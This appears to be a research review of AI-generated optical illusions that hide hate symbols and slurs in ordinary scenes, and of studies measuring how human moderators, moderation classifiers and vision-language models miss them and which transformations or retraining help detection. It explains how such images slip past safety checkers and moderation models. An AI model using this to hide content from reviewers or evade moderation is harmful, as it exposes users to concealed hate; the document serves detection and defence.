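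Geng and colleagues remade eight of the older hybrids and asked 77 people to compare the two versions. Participants consistently judged the generated pictures to be better in quality and to show both subjects more clearly. Scores from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, showed a smaller advantage. The average rose from 0.272 to 0.292 for the close-up subject and from 0.261 to 0.271 for the distant one. For the distant subject, the older hybrid scored higher in four of the eight pairs. By this measure, generation improved the visible close-up subject more reliably than the hidden distant one.

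Other ways of splitting an image give other illusions. Geng and colleagues used three frequency bands to make pictures that show a different subject at each of three distances. They also separated brightness from colour to make pictures that change in grey or in dim light, such as a rabbit whose ears become plumes of lava. Moderators who turn images grey to make them less upsetting could therefore see a different subject from the public. The researchers also made pictures that change when motion blurs them, and hybrids in which one band comes from a real photograph and the generator supplies the rest.

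In random samples, most pictures were passable, a few were excellent and some failed completely, often because one prompt dominated the image. The researchers suggest that such pictures are very unlike the generator's training images. They also warn that a method for deceiving perception could be used to spread misinformation.

### Changes since 2024

Much of the later research has tried to balance the two readings in a picture more evenly. *Diffusion-based Visual Anagram as Multi-task Learning* (2024) treats each reading as a separate task and applies existing techniques for balancing tasks that compete within one model. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) describes views that develop incompatible structures and prompts that weaken each other, which can leave a stiff, unnatural mixture. These faults are worse in models that work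 on a compressed form of the image, such as Stable Diffusion, and worst when the model takes only a few steps, as faster generators do.

Researchers have also added new ways for a picture to change. *FoldSketch* (2026) produces line drawings that turn into something else when someone folds the paper. A thumbnail would not reveal that second image, or one that appears when the picture is upside down, so checking a picture at several sizes covers only part of what generators can now hide.

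*Mirror Illusion Art* (2026) says that diffusion-based illusions take a lot of computation and that randomness in the generators makes stable results difficult, but it is referring to methods that use several prompts at once. ControlNet gives the generator an explicit template, and Ugleh's ten minutes suggest that this approach was already quick in 2023. The approach is also still used for its original purpose, hiding scannable QR codes in pictures. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented a ControlNet-based generator for such codes in *QRBTF*.

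### What a close viewer has left to notice

A hybrid made from two photographs usually looks a little blotchy up close, because photographs taken independently rarely line up everywhere.

A generator can form every part of the hidden shape from something that could plausibly be in the scene. In the street crowd, a dark stroke of the "O" is somebody's suit, and the light space inside the letter is a paler part of the scene. The image therefore has no unexplained smudges, which reviewers could otherwise learn to look for.

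The remaining clue is in the composition. Real towns seldom curl into a perfect spiral, and crowds do not normally sort themselves by the colour of their clothes. These coincidences are easiest to notice when the pattern is bold. Rose found that the messages in the viral images were usually not very subtle, and Creative Bloq said the same of the first McDonald's example, although less obvious ones followed.

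This evidence doesn't show how much harder the generated pictures are to detect. The 77 participants in the *Factorized Diffusion* comparison knew what each picture was supposed to contain and judged its quality and content. A test of concealment would have to show both kinds of picture to people who expected only one scene and count how many noticed the second scene.

Someone who notices a shape formed by natural-looking objects must still judge whether it is deliberate. People readily see faces and figures in clouds, rocks and wood grain, a tendency called pareidolia. Cauberghs (2023), in *For the Lulz?*, asks how people, let alone software, can tell a deliberately hidden message from such an accident. A legible slogan is unlikely to be accidental, but a few dark windows that resemble a face may well be, and it might not be possible to tell from the picture alone.

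### Protest, advertising and hate

Some early users had political aims. About a week after Ugleh's villages spread, a user called Pintjaguar hid the logos of Nike, Bayer and Exxon in scenes of sweatshops, deforestation and oil spills. Hyperallergic found this heavy-handed but saw it as typical of a community that wanted to take the tool away from its commercial purpose. Passos expected advertisers to adopt the technique anyway, for pictures that make people look twice and talk about what they found.

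Hateful uses appeared within weeks. Cauberghs, a researcher at the language-technology company Textgain, described them on 13 November 2023 for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. Users of the anonymous message board 4chan were already making openly hateful images with AI, and they made more after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Some then began hiding the hateful content. One user who had been posting instructions encouraged others to hide images of George Floyd and of the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature, inside ordinary scenes.

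Cauberghs found the caricature hidden in several pictures, along with Nazi symbols, portraits of Hitler, images glorifying terrorists, and racist and antisemitic slogans. In another picture, explosions over a city formed a Star of David, implying that all Jews supported the bombing of Gaza. Cauberghs argues that the joke of spotting the hidden picture makes hatred more appealing to young people, and that generators can produce more variations than human moderators can handle.

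The report establishes that people were making and sharing these images on 4chan, but it gives examples without counts, so it cannot show what share of hateful images used the technique or how many reached larger platforms. It also doesn't measure whether the images changed anyone's views. In 2025, Qu and colleagues cited a report on AI misuse as evidence that people had spread hate in this form, and in July 2026 *Now You See the Hate* still called it a blind spot in moderation. Both statements support continued concern, but a platform would need figures from its own moderation queues to decide how much effort to spend on the problem.

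### The fear of subliminal influence

Much of the alarm in September 2023 was about the idea that companies or politicians could use hidden images to control people without their knowledge. Passos called that angle "a bit sensationalist". Creative Bloq pointed out that skilled designers could already hide a logo with ordinary editing software, and that AI had mainly made this cheaper and easier.

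The best-known evidence for subliminal advertising was false. In 1957, the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have influenced cinema audiences by flashing messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola too briefly for them to notice. He had lied about the results, and the cinema's sales had not risen. Later experiments have found limited effects. Creative Bloq cites a 2005 Dutch study in which hidden messages made people like Lipton Ice more, but only if they were already thirsty. Laptop Mag describes a 2002 experiment in which researchers inserted 24 frames about thirst and Coca-Cola into an episode of *The Simpsons*. Viewers rated themselves about 27% thirstier afterward than before.

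Both experiments used brief flashes and concerned an existing bodily need, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a still picture that someone scrolls past. The hybrid-image experiments are closer in form. In those, an unnoticed scene could make people name a matching photograph a few hundredths of a second faster, a much smaller effect than changing what they buy or believe.

The sceptics are probably right to doubt that hidden images can control minds, but their argument does not apply to most of what Cauberghs found. People on 4chan shared hidden caricatures as an inside joke that others were supposed to get. Once a viewer recognizes a hate symbol in a thumbnail, it means the same as one drawn openly, and it only needs to go unnoticed by the moderator.

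## Hateful messages in generated illusions: a test of moderation tools

To measure how often such images get past reviewers, Qu and colleagues made images with known hidden messages and counted the ones that people and software missed. They presented the study at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025.

### What people saw

The researchers started with 23 written slurs and slogans, which they call hate speech, and 39 pictures of hate symbols. They used Stable Diffusion with ControlNet to place each of these 62 hateful messages in 30 harmless scenes, which gave 1,860 images. Three members of the team then judged every image independently, and the majority decided.

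The annotators judged the images in two rounds. In the first, they looked at the original image and reported any message they noticed immediately. For images that passed the first round, they then looked at altered copies, such as blurred or shrunken ones.

| Result | Hate speech | Hate symbols | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed in the original | 248 | 783 | 1,031 |
| Noticed only in the second round | 356 | 184 | 540 |
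| Incomplete or unrecognizable | 86 | 203 | 289 |
| Total | 690 | 1,170 | 1,860 |

The message was recognizable in 1,571 images, or 84.5%. The annotators' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.783, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Of the 604 images that successfully hid words, the annotators missed the words in 356 (58.9%) until they saw an altered copy. For symbols, the share was only 19%. This fits the warning from Oliva and colleagues that bold, symmetrical shapes tend to show through at close range, but the comparison is only suggestive because the researchers generated the two kinds of image slightly differently.

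These annotators knew that most of the pictures hid something, and they had a list of the possible messages. A moderator reviewing holiday photographs expects only one scene in each, as the participants in the hybrid-image experiments did, so they would probably miss more than 58.9% of the hidden words at full size.

In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made posts in which a word hidden in the picture completes a sentence and makes it harmful. They asked 114 people whether each of six posts was harmful, without mentioning hidden words. When parts of the scene formed the word, as in the "OBEY" crowd, people judged the posts harmful 71% of the time on phones and 64% on desktop computers. Four other people, told to search for hidden words, read 95.75% of them.

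The gap between those figures is hard to interpret because one group judged harm and the other read words. The unprompted group also saw an unfinished sentence across the picture, which encouraged them to look for the missing word, and a moderator would not get that help. All six posts were harmful, so the results do not show how often the same people would have objected to a harmless one. The better result on phones is consistent with small pictures revealing coarse content, though only 17 participants used a desktop computer.

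### What the software flagged

Qu and colleagues ran the 1,571 successful images through six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs. For comparison, they tested each tool on the 62 messages shown plainly and on harmless illusions that hid a digit from 0 to 9. The table gives the percentage of images that each tool flagged. For the VLMs, the figures for hidden messages are averages over three differently worded questions.

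| Tool | Plain speech | Hidden speech | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols | Harmless digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Microsoft Image Moderation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 | 2 |
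| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 | 17 |
| GPT-4V | 82.6 | 1.3 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 87.0 | 1.4 | 89.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Gemini-2 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 2.2 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 0.5 | 43.6 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 1.0 | 82.1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| CogVLM | 34.8 | 1.0 | 79.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| CogVLM-2 | 39.1 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 0.1 | not reported |

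GPT-4o flagged every plain message and almost none of the hidden ones. Its perfect score on the plain messages was guaranteed, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to screen the candidates and kept only those it classified as hateful. Gemini-2 was not used for screening, and its detection rate on speech still fell from 87% for plain messages to 3% for hidden ones.

Q16, an open-source classifier, appears to be the best of the fifteen moderation tools at detecting hidden messages. It flagged 20.9% of the hidden speech but also 17% of the harmless digits, so most of its flags on hidden speech may have had little to do with the words. GPT-4V did worse, flagging harmless digits more often than hidden slurs.

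Unlike the other models, the commercial classifiers missed most of the messages even in plain view. Omni flagged only one of 23 plain slurs. It probably didn't miss the rest for lack of visual ability, since OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. More likely, Omni checked images for fewer kinds of content than it checked text for. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists harassment as a text-only category, and EvoLink, a vendor, reports that at launch the image checks covered only violence, self-harm and sexual content. Omni's low score on hidden hate therefore reflects a gap in coverage and is little evidence of how well illusions hide messages from it.

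Even among the images whose message the annotators noticed at once at full size, no VLM flagged more than 7.2% of the hidden speech or 5.5% of the hidden symbols. A reviewer's choice of viewing size explains many of the human misses, but the VLMs' failures on these images need further explanation.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is meant to block unsafe images before they reach the user. Qu and colleagues switched it off to build their collection, then found that it would have blocked only 3.0% of the 1,860 images, compared with 65.2% of the plain slurs. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the platforms concerned.

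Several generations of models have followed the nine VLMs, so the nine VLMs' individual scores are a poor guide to a tool that a platform might use today. The weakness has lasted, though. In 2026, Peng and colleagues tested four newer models, which scored between 8 and 24 out of 100 for transcribing such text.

### Hints, step-by-step prompts and digits

The three questions put to the VLMs revealed progressively more about the image. The first asked only whether the image contained anything hateful, offensive or inappropriate. The second told the model to inspect the image for hidden patterns, and the third told it that the image was an optical illusion that might disguise letters or symbols.

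Qu and colleagues published only the average over the three questions, so the effect of each hint can't be separated out, but the average does limit how large that effect could have been. Even if all of GPT-4o's detections of hidden speech had come from the most explicit question, it would have scored only about 7% on that question. Hints have not become much more useful since. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, six newer models read less than 1% of the text hidden in an image's shading even with guidance, while people read 96.3%. With guidance, the models reported a second text more often, but they tended to make it up.

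The researchers also tried a chain-of-thought prompt, which takes a model through a task in steps. The steps were to blur the image, shrink it, raise the contrast, look for an emerging pattern and then decide. The prompt lowered the scores of eight of the nine models on hidden speech, and GPT-4o's score fell from 2.3% to 0.4%.

The likely reason is that the instructions did not change the picture, so the models had to answer from the same visual tokens as before. When the researchers blurred the images, GPT-4o flagged about half of them.

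LLaVA-Next was the exception. With the longer prompt, the share of hidden speech it flagged rose from 0.5% to 10.2%, higher than the 8.7% of slurs it had flagged in plain view. This suggests that the prompt made the model more likely to answer "yes" without helping it read the hidden text. The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this prompt, so it can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

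Worked examples do not seem to help either. Li and colleagues gave a much larger model, Qwen2.5VL-72B, three solved cases in its prompt. Its success rate at reading words formed by a scene rose from 0.56% to 0.57%.

A model might also fail because it has not learned a particular symbol, or because its safety training discourages it from repeating a slur. To test this, Qu and colleagues used 260 illusions that each hid a single digit and asked each model open-ended questions about what the image showed. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched the researchers' on all 300 digit answers they checked by hand. Gemini-2, the best VLM, named the digit 9.5% of the time, GPT-4o did so 7.4% of the time, and Qwen-VL never did. All of these models can recognize an ordinary digit, and none has a reason to avoid naming one, so they must be failing to extract the shape from the image.

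### Is the encoder at fault?

Qu and colleagues blame the vision encoder. Q16, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and the LLaVA and CogVLM models all use a version of CLIP, so the researchers examined CLIP directly.

The researchers first plotted the illusions' CLIP embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for images, on a flat map that places similar items close together. Images of the same scene formed clusters, whatever message they hid. The researchers then compared each image's embedding with two texts, a description of its surface scene and the hidden message. The embeddings matched the scene descriptions more closely.

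Finally, they made maps of the image regions that CLIP connects with a given word. For a picture of a ruined building that hides a misogynistic symbol, the maps for "truck" and "red bricks" highlighted the right places, but the maps for words describing the hidden symbol did not.

These three observations fit the diagnosis but are weak evidence for it. The clusters show that the scene affects the embedding most, as it would in any collection of forests and deserts, but a smaller trace of the message could survive inside each cluster. The text comparison sets a detailed description of the scene against a message that is sometimes one slang word. Comparing the message in the picture with messages that are not in it would have been more informative. The maps are individual examples. OpenAI and Google do not publish the encoders in GPT-4o and Gemini, so results for CLIP can only suggest what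 happens in those models.

Training experiments provide stronger evidence because they change one part of a model and keep the rest fixed. Qu and colleagues first kept CLIP fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. The classifier distinguished hateful illusions from harmless ones with 62.2% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 82.3% when they trained CLIP as well.

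Li and colleagues froze the language part of a small VLM, Qwen2.5VL-7B, and trained only its vision encoder. Its success at reading words formed by a scene rose from 0.51% to 89.33%. Training only the encoder's early layers worked nearly as well. A version with ten times as many parameters, nearly all of the extra ones in the language part, had read no more words than the small model did before training.

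Peng and colleagues tested the effect of training the language and vision parts of another model, separately and together. They scored its transcriptions by ANLS, which measures how closely an answer matches the true text on a scale from 0 to 100. The untrained model scored 26.50. Training the language part alone raised the score to 29.25, training the vision part alone to 71.12, and training both to 88.61.

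So most of the improvement can be made in the encoder. It does keep some information about the message, but the rest of the picture obscures it. Peng and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to measure traces of text in a frozen encoder. Given one picture with hidden text and one without, a probe ranked them correctly at least 95.6% of the time. For identifying characters, the best scores were 71.8% in Chinese and 61.2% in Latin script, where chance is 50%. When the probe used only the patches that formed the character, the best result for Chinese rose to 77.4%.

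*Now You See the Hate*, a follow-up study, supports the same conclusion. It used the images from Qu and colleagues and kept CLIP frozen, but trained a more complex network on top. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% from the original pictures alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless ones passed, so guessing gives 50%. The simple classifier reached only 62.2%, although the two studies used different harmless images and divided their data differently.

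The claim that the encoder is at fault is therefore mostly right, but a frozen encoder still passes on a faint version of the message, which the rest of the model rarely uses. A platform's software might learn to flag pictures that probably contain hidden text and send them to a person long before it can read the text. However, the probes learned to detect hidden text from synthetic pairs of images and might do less well on real uploads.

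### Blurring the picture and raising its contrast

If surface detail hides the message, removing some of that detail should help a model detect it without retraining. Qu and colleagues tried 12 transformations, alone and in combination, on all 15 tools. The most effective was a blur followed by histogram equalization, which spreads brightness values across the full range from black to white. It raised the share of hateful images flagged from 3% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 82% for Q16.

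The order of blurring and equalization matters. GPT-4o scored 52% with a blur alone, 4% with equalization alone, and 52% with equalization followed by a blur. A blur averages dark and light detail into similar greys, leaving the hidden letters visible but pale. Equalizing afterwards stretches those greys apart, whereas equalizing first probably mostly affects detail that the blur then removes. Shrinking the picture instead brought GPT-4o only to 18%, though that result must depend on the degree of shrinking.

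The improvement was far from universal. Gemini-2 reached 41% and LLaVA-Next 14%, and none of the four commercial classifiers got above 7%. Blurring an image to uncover a hate symbol can't be expected to help a tool that doesn't flag the symbol when it is plainly drawn.

The researchers' choice of images probably makes the method look more effective than it is. If annotators missed the message in the first round, the image entered the collection only if an annotator could find the message in an altered copy, usually a blurred one. The researchers discarded 289 images, including those whose messages no blur could reveal, so the test contains few images on which blurring was bound to fail.

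A more serious gap is that the researchers counted false alarms only on untransformed pictures, so the study doesn't show how many harmless images GPT-4o or Q16 would flag after blurring and equalization. This is a concern for Q16 because, when the researchers reduced the hateful images to edge maps, it flagged 53% of them, while GPT-4o flagged 2%. Perhaps Q16 is unusually good at recognizing content from edges, but it may simply flag pictures that look strange.

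*Now You See the Hate* did count false alarms on transformed pictures. With CLIP as the judge, no single fixed filter exceeded about 60% balanced accuracy on a mix of hateful messages and harmless digits. Some filters revealed more of the hateful messages but also caused more false alarms. These figures are for CLIP and cannot be applied to GPT-4o, but they suggest that no filter should be judged by its hits alone.

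### A classifier trained for the purpose

Qu and colleagues also trained their own detector. They combined the hateful illusions with about 1,500 harmless ones that hid digits or everyday objects such as an apple or a chair, and kept a fifth of the images for testing. The best version, which retrained all of CLIP, reached 93.8% accuracy. Of the images it flagged, 93.1% were hateful (its precision), and it caught 94.7% of the hateful images (its recall).

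The researchers warn that the collection may be too small for training and that a classifier could overfit, learning the particular examples instead of the general task. With only 62 messages and 30 scenes, a test image may well share its message or scene with dozens of training images. The study does not report a test on messages absent from the classifier's training data. *Now You See the Hate* describes a detector that compares seven versions of each picture with a library of known messages. The detector reached 93.2% balanced accuracy but did less well on families of symbols missing from its training data.

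Other results are less encouraging about retraining. *Seeing beyond the pixels*, an account by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks of its own research, describes four VLMs trained on more than 9,000 illusions. They scored at least 95% on text broken up by stripes, but between 38% and 58% on text hidden in an image's broad shapes. The consultancy's own system, which identifies the type of illusion and transforms the image before a model reads it, scored 92% on text hidden in broad shapes.

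Thoughtworks does not say which parts of the VLMs it trained. If it left the vision encoders mostly alone, its results would agree with those of Li and Peng and their colleagues, but that is a guess. Thoughtworks also tested 34 moderation tools and concluded that all fell short, but it does not give a score for any of them.

### False alarms in a large queue

An accuracy of 93.8% may not be good enough for use on a real platform, because half the images in the test were hateful and almost none of the images on a real platform are.

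On a balanced test with 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless images, a classifier with 94.7% recall flags 947 of the hateful ones. If those make up 93.1% of everything it flags, it flags 947 ÷ 0.931, or about 1,017 images, including 70 harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is therefore about 7%.

Suppose a platform receives a million images, 1,000 of which hide a hateful message. This proportion is only an example, since nobody has measured the real one.

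| Images | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hidden hateful message | 947 | 53 | 1,000 |
| Without one | about 70,000 | about 929,000 | 999,000 |

The classifier still finds 947 of the 1,000, but it also flags about 70,000 harmless pictures. Only about one flag in 75 is correct, although the classifier is no worse than it was in the test. At 14 seconds per picture, the fastest pace estimated earlier for human moderators, checking all the flags would take about 276 hours, or 35 eight-hour shifts. After dismissing 70 harmless landscapes in a row, a reviewer may also be inclined to dismiss the next one, even if it hides a hateful message.

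The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common these images are. If one in ten images hid a hateful message, as might happen on a message board where users trade such images, about 60% of the flags would be correct. The classifier could therefore be useful on that board but unworkable on a general photo service, where they would be rarer.

The 7% false alarm rate may not hold on a real platform. Every harmless image in the test was also an illusion, and Qu and colleagues did not measure false alarms on ordinary photographs, either for this classifier or for the 15 existing tools. The true rate could be much lower, since an ordinary photograph has no hidden shape to misjudge. It could also be higher, because the classifier was not trained on any ordinary photographs and so could not learn that most pictures hide nothing.

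If one image in a thousand hides a message, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for even half the flags to be correct. This test used about 300 harmless images, too few to measure a rate that low, because they would produce less than one false alarm on average.

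## Showing the reviewing model a shrunken or blurred copy

A platform that rents a commercial model can't retrain its vision encoder, but it can change the picture it sends. Blurring and equalization helped GPT-4o with the hateful illusions from Qu and colleagues. Shrinking the picture is simpler, but reported results vary widely. One team reported that 11 models recognized nearly everything hidden in a set of test images once the images were shrunk. Another team gave shrunken copies from the same set to newer models, and the best of them read about a third.

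### Near-perfect scores on HC-Bench

The high scores come from *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), which introduced HC-Bench, a collection of 112 AI-generated scenes. Half the scenes hide text, split evenly between Latin letters and other scripts, mainly Chinese. The other half hide objects such as faces, animals and vehicles. In each group, half the hidden items are common, such as the word "dog" or the shape of a cat, and half are rarer, such as the word "Wyvern" or the outline of Cologne cathedral. The researchers generated the scenes using Stable Diffusion with a ControlNet made for QR codes, so the scenes work the same way as the "OBEY" crowd.

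Researchers tested 11 VLMs, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked directly what the original images contained, no model scored above 1.78% on text or 5.36% on objects, and most scored zero. Even when the prompt named the hidden content, for example by asking whether the word "POLO" was in the picture, the best score was 10.71%. Neither advice to zoom out or adjust the contrast nor worked examples helped much.

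After the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, all 11 models scored between 91% and 100% on both text and objects. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy above 99%, but only five of the models scored that high, and the average over all 11 is about 97.6%.

The researchers chose the size based on a single picture, which hid the words "New York". All five models they tested could read the words at 32 to 128 pixels. Three could also read them at 8 to 32 pixels, and none could above 128.

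The researchers also tried to simulate squinting on the same picture. They darkened it and raised its contrast by various amounts, then tried a combination of edge detection, colour separation and histogram equalization. Nearly all of these attempts failed. Squinting helps people read a hidden word mainly by blurring the image, and this simulation didn't include a blur, so its failure is little evidence about blurring. The failure is consistent with a later result from Peng and colleagues, who found that raising contrast alone made a model slightly worse at reading hidden text.

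Li, Cai and Wang attribute the improvement to less repetition. A full-size image gave the models about 1,000 nearly identical visual tokens, and a shrunken one about 10. But a smaller image produces fewer tokens of every kind, so this drop doesn't show that repetition had been stopping the models from reading.

### A fixed blur on digits, clothes, animals and text

Blurring has given more uneven results. *Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) introduced four sets of illusions, which hid digits, clothes, animals, and strings of three to five characters. Some pictures in each set hid nothing. For the first three sets, models chose an answer from a list of ten classes plus "no illusion". The researchers then blurred every picture in the same way, turned it grey, and repeated the test.

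The table shows accuracy, as a percentage, before and after the blur for four of the eight models.

| Reader | Digits | Clothes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5 → 68.0 | 16.7 → 48.7 | 34.9 → 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 21.8 → 63.8 | 11.1 → 40.6 | 25.3 → 85.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 15.7 → 40.2 | 11.7 → 45.2 | 32.6 → 93.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.0 → 9.0 | 9.0 → 13.7 | 13.9 → 51.2 |
| People, originals only | 96.7 | 74.6 | 93.0 |

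On the blurred images, BLIP-2 did slightly better on animals than people had done on the originals, although only three people judged each set and they saw a tenth of the pictures. LLaVA-1.5 still performed at chance on digits, though it could name 55% of them when they weren't hidden.

The blur helped much less with reading. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words present. GPT-4o's rate fell from 90% to 76% and Gemini's from 90% to 83%, while people had a rate of 32% without the blur. A rough outline is enough to pick "elephant" from a short list, but reading arbitrary letters requires making out each one. Reading slogans and web addresses is closer to reading arbitrary letters.

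Blurring can also make a model less accurate. After Rostamkhani and colleagues trained CLIP on their illusions, it recognized 94.4% of the animals in the original pictures but only 88.7% in the blurred ones. Perhaps it had learned to use detail that the blur removed. The blur still helped BLIP-2, which was trained the same way, raising its accuracy on digits from 55.5% to 86.8%. So a platform would have to test blurring on its own model before relying on it.

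### The October 2026 retest

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues tested newer models on the hidden-text half of HC-Bench. They used copies reduced to an eighth of the original width and height, and copies reduced to 40 by 40 pixels. The table gives the percentage of the 56 images that each model read correctly.

| Model | Original | One-eighth size | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
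| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 33.9 | 19.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.8 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 26.8 | 19.6 |

Both teams found that models read almost nothing in the originals. Their results differed for the shrunken copies, where the older models scored 91% to 100% on text and the newer ones scored about 9% to 34%.

Leaving the hidden objects out of the retest can't explain the gap, because the older models had done about as well on text as on objects. Stricter marking is also an unlikely cause. Li, Cai and Wang already required an exact match for text and had people check the answers. The retest doesn't seem to have given partial credit either, since its percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 56 (33.9% is 19 images).

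Size might explain some of the difference. At an eighth of its original size, an HC-Bench image is about 64 to 180 pixels across, which mostly overlaps with the earlier range, and 40 pixels is well within that range. But the retest used the same reduction for every image, whereas Li, Cai and Wang give only a range. If they tried several sizes for each image and counted any success, their scores would be higher. The software in the retest also enforced a minimum size, so it enlarged the copies to roughly 256 by 256 pixels before they reached the encoder. Enlarging a picture doesn't restore lost detail, but it changes the number of tokens and how much of the hidden word each one covers.

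The difference in prompts is more serious. Li, Cai and Wang write that when a model failed the direct question, they gave it the hint containing the answer. If they did this with the shrunken copies too, a model could score by agreeing that "POLO" was there. Every image in HC-Bench hides something, so a model that always said yes would never have been wrong. Peng and colleagues define the task as transcribing whatever text the image contains, which does not reveal the answer.

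Two people also tried to read the same 56 images, with squinting allowed, and on average recovered only 35.7% of the hidden text. If they were typical, the older models read more than twice as much from tiny copies as people could from the full images. That is possible but surprising, and hints would easily explain it. But two readers are too few to settle the matter, and people have read more than 95% of the hidden text in other collections.

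Newer models may be more likely to decline a tiny picture, though their vision is unlikely to be weaker overall. On images from a working moderation system, most of GPT-6 Astra's failures with the one-eighth copies were replies that it couldn't read or view the image.

*Now You See the Hate* reports another test on HC-Bench, using the published prompts and scoring but a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B. Shrinking the images to 64 pixels on the longer side lowered the model's score from 17.0% to 2.7%, and its score on objects from 28.6% to zero. The paper's explanation is that shrinking leaves too little information for a small encoder. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family had scored above 96% in the original study, so a modest difference in model size would have to explain a very large gap in results.

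The small model reached 98.2% when it was given seven versions of each image, including blurred, outlined and high-contrast ones. An image counted as solved if any version produced a valid answer. So nearly every image had a useful version, but a reviewer who gets seven different answers doesn't know which one is right. If the procedure included the hints, the model also had seven chances to answer yes.

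The retest is probably the better guide to what a platform should expect, since a moderator can't put the hidden word in the question. Rerunning the original 11 models without hints, at one fixed size and with ordinary pictures mixed in, would show how much of the earlier result still holds.

The retest agrees much better with the original work on *Illusory VQA*. On its hidden text, the five models in the table had word error rates of 120% to 190% for the original pictures and 65% to 91% for the blurred ones. Blurring therefore helps current models read hidden text, but they still get most of the words wrong.

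### Three ways to hide a word

Results also depend on how the picture forms the letters. The posts with unfinished sentences from Li, Zhou and colleagues belong to CamHarmTI, a collection of more than 4,500 posts. Each post also has a text that is harmless by itself. A reader has to combine this text with the completed sentence to recognize, for example, a threat or an encouragement to self-harm.

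Words are hidden in the collection's images in three ways. Some images show objects, such as seashells on a beach, arranged as letters. In others, parts of an ordinary scene form the letters. The rest have a word built into changes in brightness. As a control, the researchers showed the same words as black text on white.

The table gives the percentage of words each reader recognized. For the two models the researchers trained, it shows the scores before and after training.

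| Form of the word | 12 VLMs | People told to search | Qwen2.5VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain black text | 49–100 | not tested | 100 | 76 |
| Arranged objects | 29–91 | 97 | 70 → 98 | 54 → 82 |
| Parts of a scene | 0–2 | 96 | 1 → 89 | 2 → 68 |
| Changes in brightness | 2–9 | 98 | 5 → 76 | 5 → 58 |

GPT-4o could read 90.6% of the words made from arranged objects, so odd lettering by itself isn't much of an obstacle. Models fail when the letters are not separate things in the picture. (The paper's abstract credits GPT-4o with 2.1% on words formed by a scene, but according to the full results it scored 0.3%, and the 2.1% belongs to LLaVA-1.5-7B.)

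The researchers used 500 posts of each kind for the vision-encoder training described earlier. Recognition rose by an average of 55.9 percentage points across the two models and three kinds of image, and scores on a general vision-and-language test changed little. A trained model can work from the original picture, so nobody has to guess the right size for a copy.

Shrinking the images also helped the three models that the researchers tested, both with words formed by a scene and with words hidden in brightness. Adding random noise helped only with the words formed by a scene. But the test was biased towards shrinking, because the collection favours images whose words become legible when small. The researchers scored each image partly by comparing how well text-recognition software read it before and after shrinking, and they discarded images with low overall scores. Hidden words that need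 some other treatment may therefore be under-represented.

### Letting the model choose its view

A platform could let the model decide whether and how to transform each picture, instead of applying one transformation to all of them. In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter VLM to do this. When the model is unsure, it writes a short command, such as one to shrink the image. Software carries out the command, the vision encoder processes the new picture, and the result is added to the conversation. The model can then answer or write another command.

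It can crop, resize, rotate or flip the image, remove noise, or outline edges. The researchers also tried tools for brightness, contrast, colour saturation, sharpening and thresholding, but dropped them because they made almost no difference.

Training had three stages. The model first practised on ordinary questions about images, then learned the format of the commands from examples in which many of the calls served no purpose. In the last stage it learned by trial and error when a tool was worth using. Part of the reward depended on k, the number of tool calls, and K, the maximum allowed:

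- for a correct answer with up to two calls, the reward was 1
- for a correct answer with more calls, up to K, it was 1 − (k − 2)/(K − 2)
- for a wrong answer, or more than K calls, it was 0

If K were 6, a correct answer after four calls would earn half the reward. Without such a penalty, the model tended to try one transformation after another and give needlessly long answers.

The researchers tested it on AdvOCR, their own set of 100 questions about hidden, tiny or misleading text. On the first attempt, their model got 55% right, compared with 24% for the best of the other models and 17% for GPT-5. Part of that lead comes from how they built the test, because they removed images that both GPT-5 and a large Qwen model could read and wrote the questions to make GPT-5 fail.

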